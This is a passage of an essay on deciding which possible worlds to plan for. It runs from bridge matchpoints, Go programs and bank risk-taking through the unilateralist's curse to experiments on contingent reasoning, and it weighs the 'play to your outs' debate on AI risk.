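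Matchpoints can also make it right to risk a safe contract for a very small chance of an extra trick. Suppose a declarer in three no-trumps expects every other pair to score 620 by making four spades. Taking nine tricks makes the contract but scores only 600, which loses to every other pair, just as failing would. Taking ten tricks scores 630 and beats them all. The declarer should therefore try for the tenth trick, however small the chance.

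### Go programs that cared only about winning

In the board game Go, players surround territory with stones, and the player with more points at the end wins, whatever the margin. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, learned to estimate its chance of winning and used those estimates to choose its moves.

AlphaGo could give points away when it was ahead, because it rated a move that would win by 20 points almost the same as one that would win by one. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) traces AlphaGo's weak endgame moves to training that rewarded only a win or a loss. Commentators called one of its moves in the second game against Lee "slack", although AlphaGo won the game.

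Its successor, AlphaZero, behaves similarly in Hex, which has no score. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) describes a position where AlphaZero could finish the game but sometimes plays a useless move instead. It estimates its chance of winning at above 99% after every available move, so its estimates barely distinguish the quickest win from a slower one. The useless moves do no harm if those estimates are right.

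The fourth game against Lee showed how AlphaGo could play when it was behind. Lee's 78th move, an unexpected play in the centre, turned the game in his favour. AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% on the next move, and its estimate fell sharply only around move 87. It then made a series of poor moves, including threats that could succeed only if Lee failed to answer them. Lee answered them, and AlphaGo eventually resigned.

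AlphaGo was playing to a bad out, because it needed Lee to miss an obvious threat, which a top professional is very unlikely to do. Solid moves would have kept the game closer and left Lee more chances to make a subtler error. Even a program that cares only about winning should prefer those moves, provided it can tell a 1% chance of winning from a 2% chance.

The difficulty of telling them apart shows up in the formula that Morandin and colleagues use. Their program, SAI, estimates how its chance of winning would change if it received x bonus points:

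chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−β(α + x))).

Here α is the program's expected lead, including the usual compensation for the player who moves second, and β is larger when the program is more certain about that lead. When β = 1, a move that gives away three points lowers the program's chance of winning by only 0.09 percentage points if it is ten points ahead, but by 45 percentage points if the game is level. A program that is far ahead or far behind can therefore easily miss a mistake that would be obvious in a close game.

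SAI can therefore evaluate moves as if the score were closer than it is, adding points to its own score when it is losing and subtracting them when it is winning. This helped it win by larger margins and recover from severe disadvantages against weaker opponents. Trained on a small 9×9 board, it also beat a professional-level player who had a six-point head start.

KataGo, a program by David Wu, adds the score directly to its aims. In Wu (2019), *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, plus a bonus or penalty of

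c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

In this formula, x is the final margin, x₀ is KataGo's estimate of that margin at the start of its search, and b is the width of the board, usually 19. The weight c began at 0.5, and Wu reduced it to 0.4 after two days of training.

The arctangent makes each further point count for less. With c = 0.5, finishing ten points better than expected adds 0.154 to the bonus. The next ten points add 0.104, and the 20 after that add only 0.101, so KataGo gains little by gambling on a huge margin. Even the narrowest win is worth more than any loss, because the bonus always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. But KataGo may still give up some chance of winning for a better score, since finishing ten points better than expected is worth as much as 7.7 percentage points of win probability.

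When Wu trained a version without the score term, it learned more slowly. Its search also favoured a wider range of moves, which gave the program a less precise example to learn from. These shorter training runs only reached about the level of an expert amateur, so they don't show that the term helps the strongest programs. Wu also included the term because it makes KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games.

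Maximising only the score works much worse. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to maximise its expected margin in 9×9 Go. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was about 1,500 points below SAI's, which by the usual formula means it would beat SAI about once in 5,600 games. It also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper.

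The program often had a clear advantage in those games and still lost. In level positions where it could have settled for a narrow win, it would play for a larger margin and then collapse. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better position. This fits its aim, since one 30-point win and nine two-point losses give a better average margin than ten one-point wins. But the result comes from a single training run, and the program may have been weak partly because margins are harder to learn from than wins and losses.

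KataGo's result suggests that the score can be useful even when only winning matters. A larger lead protects a player against their own misjudgements, and a smaller deficit means that more of the opponent's possible mistakes could let the player win. A losing player who can't tell which of several tiny chances of winning is largest may do better by keeping the deficit small for a while. Jones could not have used this approach against Ruel, because he had only one or two draws left and could see what each would do.

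### Expected utility as the chance of meeting a target

Matchpoints reduce a bridge score to wins and losses against other pairs. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) showed that expected utility can always be written similarly, as the chance of doing at least as well as an uncertain benchmark.

The proof is short. Scale the utilities so that the worst possible result has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Utility then rises from 0 to 1 as results improve, just as the probability of meeting an uncertain target does. So let T be a random target, independent of the plan's result, for which

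U(x) = P(T ≤ x).

If a plan gives a random result X, its expected utility is

Σ P(X = x) × U(x) = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = P(X ≥ T).

*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extended this to Savage's theory, in which people supply their own probabilities. If someone's choices satisfy Savage's axioms, nobody can tell from those choices whether the person is maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting a target.

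In the poker tournament, for example, prizes of 50, 30 and 20 give the short stack scaled utilities of 1, 1/3 and 0. These are equivalent to a target that is first place with probability 2/3 and second place or better with probability 1/3. The short stack meets this target 29.5% of the time after folding and 54.8% of the time after winning the all-in bet. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 53.9%, the same break-even chance as before.

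Both roulette players also fit this description. One has a fixed target of 200 units. The other values every unit equally, so their target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200. Keeping 100 units meets this random target half the time, and the bold bet meets it 47.4% of the time.

Much of the binary view still holds if a world includes the target as well as the cards or the spin of the wheel. Every result is then a win or a loss again, so the earlier proof applies and the player can ignore the settled worlds. The gambler with the uncertain target faces four kinds of world.

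| Spin | Target is 100 or less | Target is above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | both plans meet it (23.7%) | only the bet meets it (23.7%) |
| Not red | only keeping the money meets it (26.3%) | neither plan meets it (26.3%) |

Removing the worlds where both plans succeed or both fail leaves a 26.3% chance that only keeping the money succeeds and a 23.7% chance that only the bet does, so the gambler should keep the money.

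But this doesn't justify ignoring every world in which the ambitious plan fails. If the spin isn't red, the gambler can't reach 200, but keeping 100 units would still meet the target half the time. A gambler who ignored those worlds would wrongly bet. The gambler also needs to know how likely each target is, which takes the same information as specifying a utility function.

Sometimes the target is real, as in Bordley and LiCalzi's example of a company that has to meet its customers' requirements without knowing exactly what they are. In other cases, it is harder to say what the target represents. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it could be what a person would get by not taking part, a minimum they need but don't know exactly, or what someone in their position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these completely convinces them.

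The target form also doesn't make expected utility theory easier to accept. The proof for two outcomes didn't depend on the theory, but with several prizes, a suitable independent target exists only if the person's choices already follow the theory. Someone who prefers 1A and 2B in Allais's gambles has no such target.

It also matters whether the benchmark is independent of the acts. In *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) study choices based on the chance of beating any benchmark, with expected utility as the special case where the two are independent. Matchpoints generally fall outside that case because the other pairs hold the same cards. Suppose three layouts are equally likely and every other declarer takes the usual line.

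| Layout | Usual line | Alternative line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 630 |
| 2 | 630 | 660 |
| 3 | 660 | 600 |

Both lines score 600, 630 and 660 equally often, so any fixed utility for those scores ranks them equally. The usual line always ties with the other declarers at matchpoints, but the alternative beats them in two layouts out of three. A declarer who knew only how often each line produced each score could not tell which was better at matchpoints.

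## What changes when a plan alters the worlds set aside

A bridge declarer can't move a missing queen from one opponent's hand to the other by choosing a different line of play. But outside card games, a plan often affects the worlds its maker has set aside. It can prevent a success that would otherwise have happened, or make a defeat worse. Someone who ignores either effect can't rely on the card player's proof.

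### A rescue that lowers the chance of success

Suppose a group is trying to prevent a disaster, and its present course has a 90% chance of failing. Someone proposes a drastic plan that would rescue 2% of the worlds where the present course fails but ruin 30% of the worlds where the present course succeeds.

The proposer argues that the group is probably lost anyway, so it should plan for the worlds where it is lost, since the plan can only help there. Jones could reason this way about his draws because no play could win in the worlds he ignored. But this group would be ignoring the 10% of worlds where it wins by carrying on as before.

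The plan adds 0.9 × 2% = 1.8 percentage points to the chance of success and removes 0.1 × 30% = 3 points. The chance of success falls from 10% to 8.8%.

In general, let f be the chance that the present course fails, r the share of failing worlds that the plan rescues and h the share of succeeding worlds that it ruins. The plan raises the chance of success if f × r is greater than (1 − f) × h, which rearranges to

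f > h/(r + h) = 0.3/0.32 = 93.75%.

| Chance that the present course fails | Points added | Points removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 15.00 | −14.00 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 6.00 | −4.40 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 3.00 | −1.20 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 1.50 | +0.40 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 0.30 | +1.68 |

"We are probably lost anyway" is true in the last four rows, but the plan helps in only two of them, so anyone making this claim needs to say how likely failure is. In the earlier example with lines A and B, an optimist and a pessimist could agree on the better line while disagreeing about how likely they were to lose. Here, someone who puts the chance of failure at 90% and someone who puts it at 95% should make opposite choices.

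A person who is unsure how likely the present course is to fail should average the estimates, weighted by their confidence in each theory. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a bleak theory, on which the present course fails 99.9% of the time, and 20% confident in a theory on which it fails half the time. The overall chance of failure is 89.9%, so this person should reject the plan, even though it would help if the bleak theory is true.

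### The Lazy Argument

The proposer treats a result as fixed when the group's own choice helps to determine it. The ancient Lazy Argument makes the same mistake. Critics of fatalism, the belief that fate decides everything, used it to argue that fatalists had no reason to do anything. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, even if you call one. So calling a doctor is pointless. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied that some events are fated together. You may be fated to call the doctor and to recover as a result.

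In *Bringing About the Past*, the philosopher Michael Dummett (1964) describes a version of this argument that was popular in London during the wartime bombing. When the siren sounds, either a bomb is going to kill you in this raid or it isn't. If it is, your precautions won't work, and if it isn't, you don't need them, so you may as well stay where you are.

Dummett allows the fatalist to say that if you are going to survive, you will survive even if you take no precautions. But on this loose use of "if", the statement is false only when you take no precautions and die. It is true of anyone who goes to the shelter, including someone who would have died in bed, so it can't show that the shelter made no difference.

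Some invented figures show where the argument goes wrong.

| Where the bombs fall | Chance | If you stay in bed | If you go to the shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close enough to kill you in either place | 0.5% | death | death |
| Close enough to kill you only in bed | 1.5% | death | survival |
| Nowhere near | 98% | survival | survival |

Going to the shelter cuts the risk of death from 2% to 0.5%. The fatalist sorts the possible nights into those on which you die and those on which you survive, and finds that the shelter is useless in both groups. But on the nights in the middle row, you die if you stay in bed and survive if you go to the shelter, so the probabilities of the two groups depend on what you do.

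The argument would be sound if it sorted the nights by something you can't affect, such as where the bombs fall. Your choice would then make no difference in the top and bottom rows, and the middle row would favour the shelter. Jones's reasoning at Honolulu was sound because he sorted his worlds by the order of his deck, which he couldn't affect. A planner who says "we are lost anyway" has to show that the group would lose under every available plan.

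Two main versions of decision theory give different answers in another of Dummett's cases. A chief dances to make the young men of his tribe brave on a lion hunt. He keeps dancing during their two-day journey home, because in his experience they prove to have been brave more often when he does. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its effects, he should stop when the hunt ends. Under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by how likely good results are given that he performs it, he should continue if he still trusts the correlation. The same difference could arise over a drastic plan if groups tend to adopt such plans when their position is bad. Adopting one would then be bad news even if it did no harm, which could count against it under the evidential theory but not under the causal one. The two theories give the same answer about the shelter, and about a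 plan that ruins 30% of successes, because in both cases the act causes the difference.

### Gambling for resurrection

A plan can also do damage in worlds it has no chance of saving. The person who chooses the plan may not mind if the damage falls on someone else. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and their usual example is a failing bank.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors and other creditors $100 million, but its assets are worth only $90 million. If it closes now, the owners get nothing and the creditors lose $10 million. The owners don't have to make up the shortfall, because the law limits their losses to what they invested. Instead of closing the bank, they could make a bet with a 10% chance of raising the assets to $130 million and a 90% chance of reducing them to $70 million.

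| Choice | Assets | Owners receive | Creditors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | $90m | $0 | $10m |
| Bet, and win (10%) | $130m | $30m | $0 |
| Bet, and lose (90%) | $70m | $0 | $30m |
| Bet, on average | $76m | $3m | $27m |

On average, the bet loses $14 million, with the owners gaining $3 million and the creditors losing $17 million. If one person owned the bank and bore all its losses, that person would gain $40 million or lose $20 million, so by the break-even rule the bet would need a 33.3% chance of winning. But the owners lose nothing more when the bet fails, so any chance above zero is enough for them. If only their own money counts, they are right to play to their outs. Where a government insures the deposits, the insurer bears much of the creditors' loss.

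In *Book Value Risk Management of Banks*, Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for this behaviour in the United States in 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply. Higher rates reduce the value of the long-term bonds and loans that banks hold. A bank can protect itself by hedging, which means holding contracts that gain value when rates rise. Granja and colleagues gathered hedging figures from the filings of 258 publicly traded banks, along with regulatory reports from 1,271 banks.

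They sorted the publicly traded banks that reported hedges into four equal groups by how their hedging changed during 2022. In the group with the largest cuts, hedges fell by about 30 percentage points as a share of the banks' securities. Banks with less capital, and banks that relied more on uninsured deposits, tended to cut their hedges more.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 and 0.4% a year later. The change raised the duration of its assets, a measure of their sensitivity to interest rates, from 3.7 to 5.6 years. This meant that a rise of one percentage point in rates would reduce the assets' value by about 5.6% instead of 3.7%. The bank would keep the profit if rates fell, but its creditors and the federal deposit insurer would bear most of the loss if it failed.

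This fits the theory, but it doesn't show the bankers' motives. Hedges had become valuable by then, so a bank might have sold them to collect the gain. Granja and colleagues only "speculate" that some vulnerable banks were gambling for resurrection.

A larger study, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019), found the opposite pattern. It used quarterly reports from US commercial banks in two periods that each included a banking crisis, with 15,915 banks in 1985–1994 and 8,131 in 2005–2014. It counted a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on two measures: its equity as a share of assets, and the number of standard deviations by which its earnings would have to fall to wipe out that equity. These banks had about a one-in-five chance of failing within three years, compared with about one in fifty for all banks.

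In the year after becoming distressed, the banks raised their equity ratios by about 0.80 percentage points in the earlier period and 0.55 in the later one. They made fewer loans, cut dividends, issued shares and lowered the interest they paid on deposits, and several measures of their riskiness fell. The two periods had very different regulations, so Ben-David and colleagues suspect that other pressures also discourage banks from taking risks, such as managers' concern for their reputations and the chance that depositors may withdraw their money if a bank looks unsafe.

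The two studies can both be right. *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020), a later version of the work, limits the conclusion to what happens on average, which leaves room for a minority of banks to gamble. Earlier research that Ben-David and colleagues review is also divided. One study found that banks whose share price had slumped took more risk. Another found that about a third of Italian banks recovered after large falls in profit, and that these were the banks that had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. At those banks, caution may have been the better out even for the owners.

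### Leaders who are losing a war

Political leaders can face the same incentive. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) models a leader who knows more than the public about whether a war is worth fighting. The public wants to discourage reckless wars, but it sees only how a war turns out and can't tell whether the decision was sensible when the leader made it, so it removes leaders who lose.

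This discourages leaders from starting reckless wars, but it gives a leader who is already losing a reason to continue. Ending the war means losing office, while continuing it might bring victory and, if it doesn't, leads to the same loss of office. The leader may therefore continue a war that the public would end if it knew the facts. The public could promise to forgive leaders who stop, but then leaders would have less to fear from starting a reckless war.

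*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) shows that the problem doesn't require hidden information. In its model, the leader cares only about staying in office and needs the support of half of a group of backers. The result of the war is a number between 0 and 1, which in one country is also the chance that each backer supports the leader. With 200 backers, the paper's formula gives a leader who settles for 0.4 about an 8% chance of staying in office. A gamble with equal chances of 0.3 and 0.5 has the same average result but raises the leader's chance to about 25%.

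A leader who is ahead should settle rather than gamble. A settlement at 0.6 gives about a 92% chance of staying in office, and an even gamble between 0.5 and 0.7 reduces that chance to about 75%.

The main example in Goemans and Fey is Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. They argue that Germany's leaders badly needed a better peace than the one on offer and knew the submarines would probably bring the United States into the war. If so, the leaders accepted a greater risk of a heavy defeat because even a moderate defeat would have cost them their positions.

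### When to concede a game

A Magic player who refuses to concede the first game can hurt their own chances of winning the match by using up the time left for later games. A match usually goes to the first player to win two games, so the player can still win it in the worlds where they lose the first.

In a lesson called "Know When to Give Up!", Elias says one of the worst feelings in Magic is an unintentional draw, or a loss, from playing on for a thousand-to-one chance. The danger is greatest against slow players and in matches with control decks, which are built to win long games. He first pictures the cards he would have to draw to recover. Then he considers the rest of the match, including whether he is the favourite and whether his sideboard would greatly improve his later games.

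Suppose a player has a 2% chance of saving the first game and would win each later game 60% of the time. If the player concedes at once, there is time for two more games, and the chance of winning both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If the player continues, assume a 25% chance that there will be no time for a third game. Then the chance of winning the match is

0.98 × 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.02 × (0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.60) ≈ 28.0%.

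The first term covers the cases where the player loses the first game but still has time to win the other two. The second covers the cases where the player saves the first game and needs only one more win. With these figures, the player should concede unless the chance of saving the first game exceeds about 17.6%.

Elias makes an exception for elimination games, where you do whatever you need to. His unlikely win with Tendrils of Agony came in the second game of a match, after he had lost the first. Conceding would have ended the match, so it could not have saved time for a later game.

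### Several people with different outs

A card player decides alone, but a commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that the advice doesn't scale to groups. The commenter expected 100 people trying to follow it without shared leadership to do "a bunch of random stuff", often at cross-purposes. One reason, according to another commenter, is that such plans do more damage when their assumptions fail if different people have committed to different plans.

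The drastic plan from earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose the present course has a 95% chance of failing, which is high enough that one such plan raises the chance of success. Now suppose several people carry out different plans of this kind at the same time. Each plan would succeed in a different 2% of the failing worlds, and has an independent 30% chance of ruining any success, including one that another person's plan would have produced.

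| Number of plans | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 5.4% |
| 2 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.9% |

Each person could correctly calculate that their plan would help if nobody else acted. But if three people act on that calculation, they do worse than if none of them had acted. A group with shared leadership could choose one plan and carry out only that one.

Acting separately isn't harmful in itself. If ten research teams each have an independent 2% chance of solving a problem and can't harm one another's work, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3%. In that case, they should pursue different outs.

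Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all care only about the common good. Any one of them can act alone to launch an initiative that affects everyone. If each follows their own judgement, the group will launch the initiative more often than it should. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

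It happens because the most optimistic person decides. Suppose an initiative would do 1 unit of harm, and each person's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. One person acting alone would mistakenly think it beneficial 15.9% of the time. With 11 people whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

1 − 0.841¹¹ ≈ 85%.

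If the group acted only when a majority thought the initiative was beneficial, the chance would fall to about 0.4%. A majority vote would also approve an initiative worth 1 unit of benefit about 99.6% of the time, so in this example the group would lose very little by voting.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to an auction, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Someone about to carry out a drastic plan should likewise ask why others who could have done it have not. Their inaction is evidence against the plan if they considered it and decided it was harmful, but much weaker evidence if they never thought of it.

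EA Forum (2022), from a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the examples of leaking information about weapons technologies and introducing rabbits to Australia. As remedies, it suggests discussing a plan with others first, deciding as a group or deferring to other members' views. Bostrom and colleagues propose a general principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone.

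The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the principle, and says that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support it. A rule that stops one person from doing harm can also stop one person from doing something valuable that most people misjudge. The majority vote works so well in the example because the errors are independent. If everyone shared the same mistaken belief, a vote would only confirm it. The case for conformity is therefore strongest when an initiative could do great harm that nobody can undo, and weakest when people can try it on a small scale and stop.

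### Whether drastic plans pass their own test

The figures support a stronger version of Ladish's reply that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work. A plan that cuts the chance of success from 10% to 8.8% isn't an out. Someone trying to maximise the chance of winning would reject it without needing a separate rule against drastic measures.

A commenter accepted much of this but pointed out that it is easier to devise a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. Even if Ladish's slogan encourages most readers to do useful work, a few who reach the wrong conclusion could outweigh them. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but considered the shortage of good plans a bigger problem. He also argued that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That is limited comfort, since the cult's 1995 nerve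 gas attack on the Tokyo subway still killed more than a dozen people.

The reply also does not rule out gambling for resurrection. The bank's owners pass the test because their bet raises the bank's chance of survival from zero to 10%, but the test doesn't count the extra $20 million that the creditors lose when the bet fails.

Even when a drastic plan raises the overall chance of success, the margin can be small. If the present course has a 95% chance of failing, the plan that ruins 30% of successes helps only if it rescues more than 1.58% of failures. Its proposer estimated that it would rescue 2%. If it rescues only 1.5%, it makes success less likely, and few people can estimate the effect of an untried plan to within half a percentage point.

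## Whether the outs can be known

A card player usually has much better information than someone with an untried plan. Jones knew which cards he had put in his deck, so at Honolulu he could list everything he might draw. He knew from the rules what each card would do, and from Ruel's life total how much damage he needed. A player with that information can check each unseen card and list every out.

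The list of outs is less certain when it depends on the opponent. A poker player can't tell whether a second ace will win without knowing the opponent's hand, and Elias could win with Tendrils of Agony only if his opponent cancelled the wrong spells. But the possibilities are limited. With 46 cards unseen, an opponent in Texas hold 'em can have only 1,035 two-card hands, and a computer can easily check them all.

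### Unknown outs and false ones

In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Joe Collman objects that life offers no such list. He warns that something that looks like an out may not be one, and that the outs a person knows about may be only a small share of the total. He suggests that anyone who adopts Ladish's slogan should first imagine someone repeatedly screaming at them that they do not know all their outs.

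Collman warns that playing to the outs you can think of feels the same as playing to your outs, even while you ruin others that you haven't noticed. He gives the example of buying more time to solve alignment, which some people would count as an out. Many bad plans could buy time, some with terrible side effects, and they would look rational to anyone who assumed there was no other way to avoid disaster. People can make that assumption without stating it, just by forgetting to ask whether someone else has found another approach or will find one.

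Another commenter goes further and would play to outs only when "extremely sure" of having found them all, which in practice means almost never, because outs can be very hard to identify even in games slightly more complex than Magic. Otherwise, this commenter would make generally sound moves. One of a losing player's outs may be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, and sound moves will nearly always make better use of that than a desperate one. AlphaGo gave up chances of this kind when it made threats that Lee could easily answer.

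Ladish agrees that outs are hard to find, but his advice already included looking for them, which he says might take up most of a person's time. He knew of no outs himself, so he was working on things that an out would probably need. He also expects that in most worlds where humanity survives, some people will have found outs and played to them.

The commenter also replied that if the advice is really to learn more about the game, it shouldn't be called playing to your outs. That is a fair complaint about the name, but it doesn't settle how much effort someone should put into an out they have already found.

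### A devoted plan against general preparation

Suppose a group knows of one out, which has a 1% chance of coming up. A plan devoted to that out succeeds 90% of the time if it comes up and never otherwise. The group could instead choose general preparation, which succeeds in 20% of winnable worlds, whatever makes them winnable. Let u be the total probability of worlds winnable only through outs the group hasn't thought of.

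The devoted plan wins with probability 0.9 × 1% = 0.9%. General preparation wins with probability 0.2 × (1% + u). The devoted plan is therefore better if

0.9% > 0.2% + 0.2u,

which rearranges to

u < 0.7%/0.2 = 3.5%.

The group can therefore be right to concentrate on the out it knows even if unknown outs are three times as likely. If the devoted plan succeeds in a share d of the worlds it is meant for, and general preparation succeeds in a share g of all winnable worlds, concentrating is better when the known out makes up more than g/d of the winnable worlds. Here that threshold is 0.2/0.9, or about 22%.

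The overall chance of winning does not affect this comparison. If the known out had a chance of 0.01% instead of 1%, the limit for the unknown outs would fall to 0.035%, and the required share would still be 22%. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree on the plan, as they could with lines A and B, if they agree on what share of the outs they know.

That share is hard to estimate, since nobody can count outs they haven't thought of. A group that has seen many similar problems solved could ask how many of the solutions it would have listed beforehand. If it would have listed one in ten, the devoted plan in this example is a mistake. No such record exists for a problem unlike any before it.

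Collman's other warning, that the known out may be false, weakens the case for the devoted plan. Let t be the chance that the known out is real, and assume that its worlds are lost if it is false. The devoted plan then wins with probability 0.9% × t, and general preparation wins with probability 0.2 × (1% × t + u). The devoted plan is better only if u is below 3.5% × t. The table assumes that u, the total chance of the unknown outs, is 2%.

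| Chance that the known out is real | Devoted plan wins | General preparation wins | Devoted plan is better if u is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90% | 0.60% | 3.50% |
| 50% | 0.45% | 0.50% | 1.75% |
| 20% | 0.18% | 0.44% | 0.70% |

A 50% chance that the out is false halves the devoted plan's chance of winning but reduces general preparation's chance by only a sixth. If people also tend to be too optimistic about their own schemes, as Yudkowsky thinks, they should lower t further.

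The group may not have to choose one or the other. Take the case where u is exactly 3.5%, so that each plan wins 0.9% of the time. Suppose that half the effort would be enough for the devoted plan to succeed in 70% of its worlds, and for general preparation to succeed in 15% of the worlds with unknown outs. Doing both would then win at least

0.7 × 1% + 0.15 × 3.5% ≈ 1.2%

of the time. Splitting the effort helps here because the first half of it does most of the good. It would not help with a plan that needs everything the group has.

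Searching can also be worth the time it takes. Suppose there is a second out with a 2% chance, which the group might find if it looked, but that the search would leave less time for the plan itself and cut the success rate of any devoted plan from 90% to 75%. If s is the chance of finding the second out, the group wins with probability

0.75 × (s × 2% + (1 − s) × 1%) = 0.75% × (1 + s).

This is more than 0.9% if s is above one in five. Ladish's advice to keep looking is therefore sound when there is time and a reasonable chance of finding something. Jones had no time to look, and he already knew what was in his deck.

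When a group knows of no outs, a devoted plan has no target, and general preparation is better as long as any unknown outs exist. Yudkowsky described his own position this way in a 2021 discussion quoted in *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*. He saw no way out through hard work alone and recommended preparing for an unknown miracle.

### Votes that decide and bids that win

A player with a complete list of outs still has to reason correctly about them. Economists have studied similar reasoning in elections and auctions, where a person's choice often matters only in some cases.

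A single vote changes the result of an election only if the other votes leave it undecided. So a voter who cares about the result should ask which choice would be better in that case. It may not be the choice that looks best at first, because how other people voted is evidence about which candidate is better.

In *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that people who know little about the candidates may prefer to abstain, even when voting is no burden, because in the cases where their vote matters it may overrule people who know more.

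*Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (Esponda and Vespa, 2023) used a simpler election. A jar holds seven white balls and three black ones, and a computer draws one at random. The participant and two computerised voters then vote on its colour. If the ball is white, both computerised voters vote White. If it is black, one votes White and the other Black. The participant knows these rules but sees neither the ball nor the other votes, and wins $5 if the majority names the right colour.

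| Ball | Chance | Computers' votes | Participant votes White | Participant votes Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | White, White | $5 | $5 |
| Black | 30% | White, Black | $0 | $5 |

Voting Black always wins, while voting White wins only 70% of the time. If the ball is white, the participant wins with either vote, so they should plan for a black ball even though it is less likely. But 84.8% of participants voted White.

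A bidder should likewise suppose that the bid has won and ask whether it was too high, since a losing bid normally costs nothing. If several companies bid for an oil field, the highest bid will tend to come from the company that overestimated the oil the most. A company that bids what it thinks the field is worth will therefore usually pay too much if it wins. Economists call this the winner's curse.

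The winner's curse can happen even when most people underestimate the prize. Thaler (1988) describes auctions of jars of coins worth $8.00. The average estimate of their value was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost about $2.

### Experiments on reasoning from the cases that count

The voters might have erred because they didn't notice which case matters, or because they noticed but didn't reason from it. Esponda and Vespa tried to separate these explanations. In a second version of their election, they told participants what they would earn if the computers agreed, then asked how they wanted to vote if the computers disagreed. Participants still had to commit before learning anything, so the decision was the same as before. The proportion voting White fell from 84.8% to 46%.

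In a third version, the experimenters explained to 71 people when their vote would matter and what they would earn in each case, but then just asked them to vote. 77.5% voted White, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the first version. Apparently people need to know which worlds matter and also imagine being in one of them, as Jones did when he asked what he would want to have done if he drew a Helix.

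The study had 1,164 participants and five problems, including the election and an auction in which the winner paid the other bidder's bid. Winning brought $5.50 minus that bid, and losing brought $3. Esponda and Vespa told participants that their computerised rival was equally likely to bid $0.50, $4.50 or $8.50, and let them bid any whole number of dollars from 1 to 8. Any such bid would beat $0.50 and lose to $8.50, so the choice mattered only if the rival bid $4.50. Winning would then bring $1 rather than $3, so bidding $5 or more was a mistake. In the usual version, 32.3% of participants made this mistake, compared with 12.9% of those asked to choose a bid for the case where the rival bid $4.50.

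The same treatment did not help with Allais's gambles. Among people who saw them in the usual form, 19.1% violated Savage's postulate P2, compared with 28.6% of those who chose while supposing that the ticket was one where the gambles differed. The difference may be due to chance. Allais's choices may therefore reflect some people's considered preferences, as Buchak's theory allows. Voting White is harder to defend, because voting Black never pays less.

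Esponda and Vespa published an earlier set of voting experiments as *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (2014). Their working paper, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (2012), describes four groups totalling 237 participants. In the main task, a participant voted on the colour of a ball alongside two computers. Both computers always voted Red if the ball was red, but might vote Red or Blue if it was blue. They could therefore disagree only if the ball was blue, so the right vote was Blue, however many red balls were in the jar.

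In one group of 60 people, who saw no results, only about 22% were voting correctly after 45 rounds. In another group of 58, who saw the result of every round, about half were. Two questions that hinted at the answer made little difference. A full written explanation raised the proportion in the first group from 28% to 57%. Many participants who followed the explanation in the next round voted incorrectly when the colours switched.

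Another 58 people saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and 78% voted correctly when the computers disagreed. Esponda and Vespa then asked the same people to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes, and only 21% gave the right advice. Most of them could work out what a disagreement meant when they saw one, but not when they had to imagine it.

Other voting experiments have been more encouraging. In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found that in several versions of a jury game, many participants voted as if they had considered when their vote would be decisive. They largely failed to do so in another version, and Ward suggests that the other voters' strategies in that version may have been too counterintuitive to learn from.

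People may also give imagined evidence less weight than they should. Robson's declarer had to suppose that East held the ace and work out what followed. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023) compared how people change their beliefs when they receive information with how they think they would change them if they received it. Ideally, the two should match. A later version of the paper reports that people treat evidence as less informative when it is only hypothetical. Someone who does this could plan for the right out and still miss what else would be true if it came.

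### The same mistake without rivals

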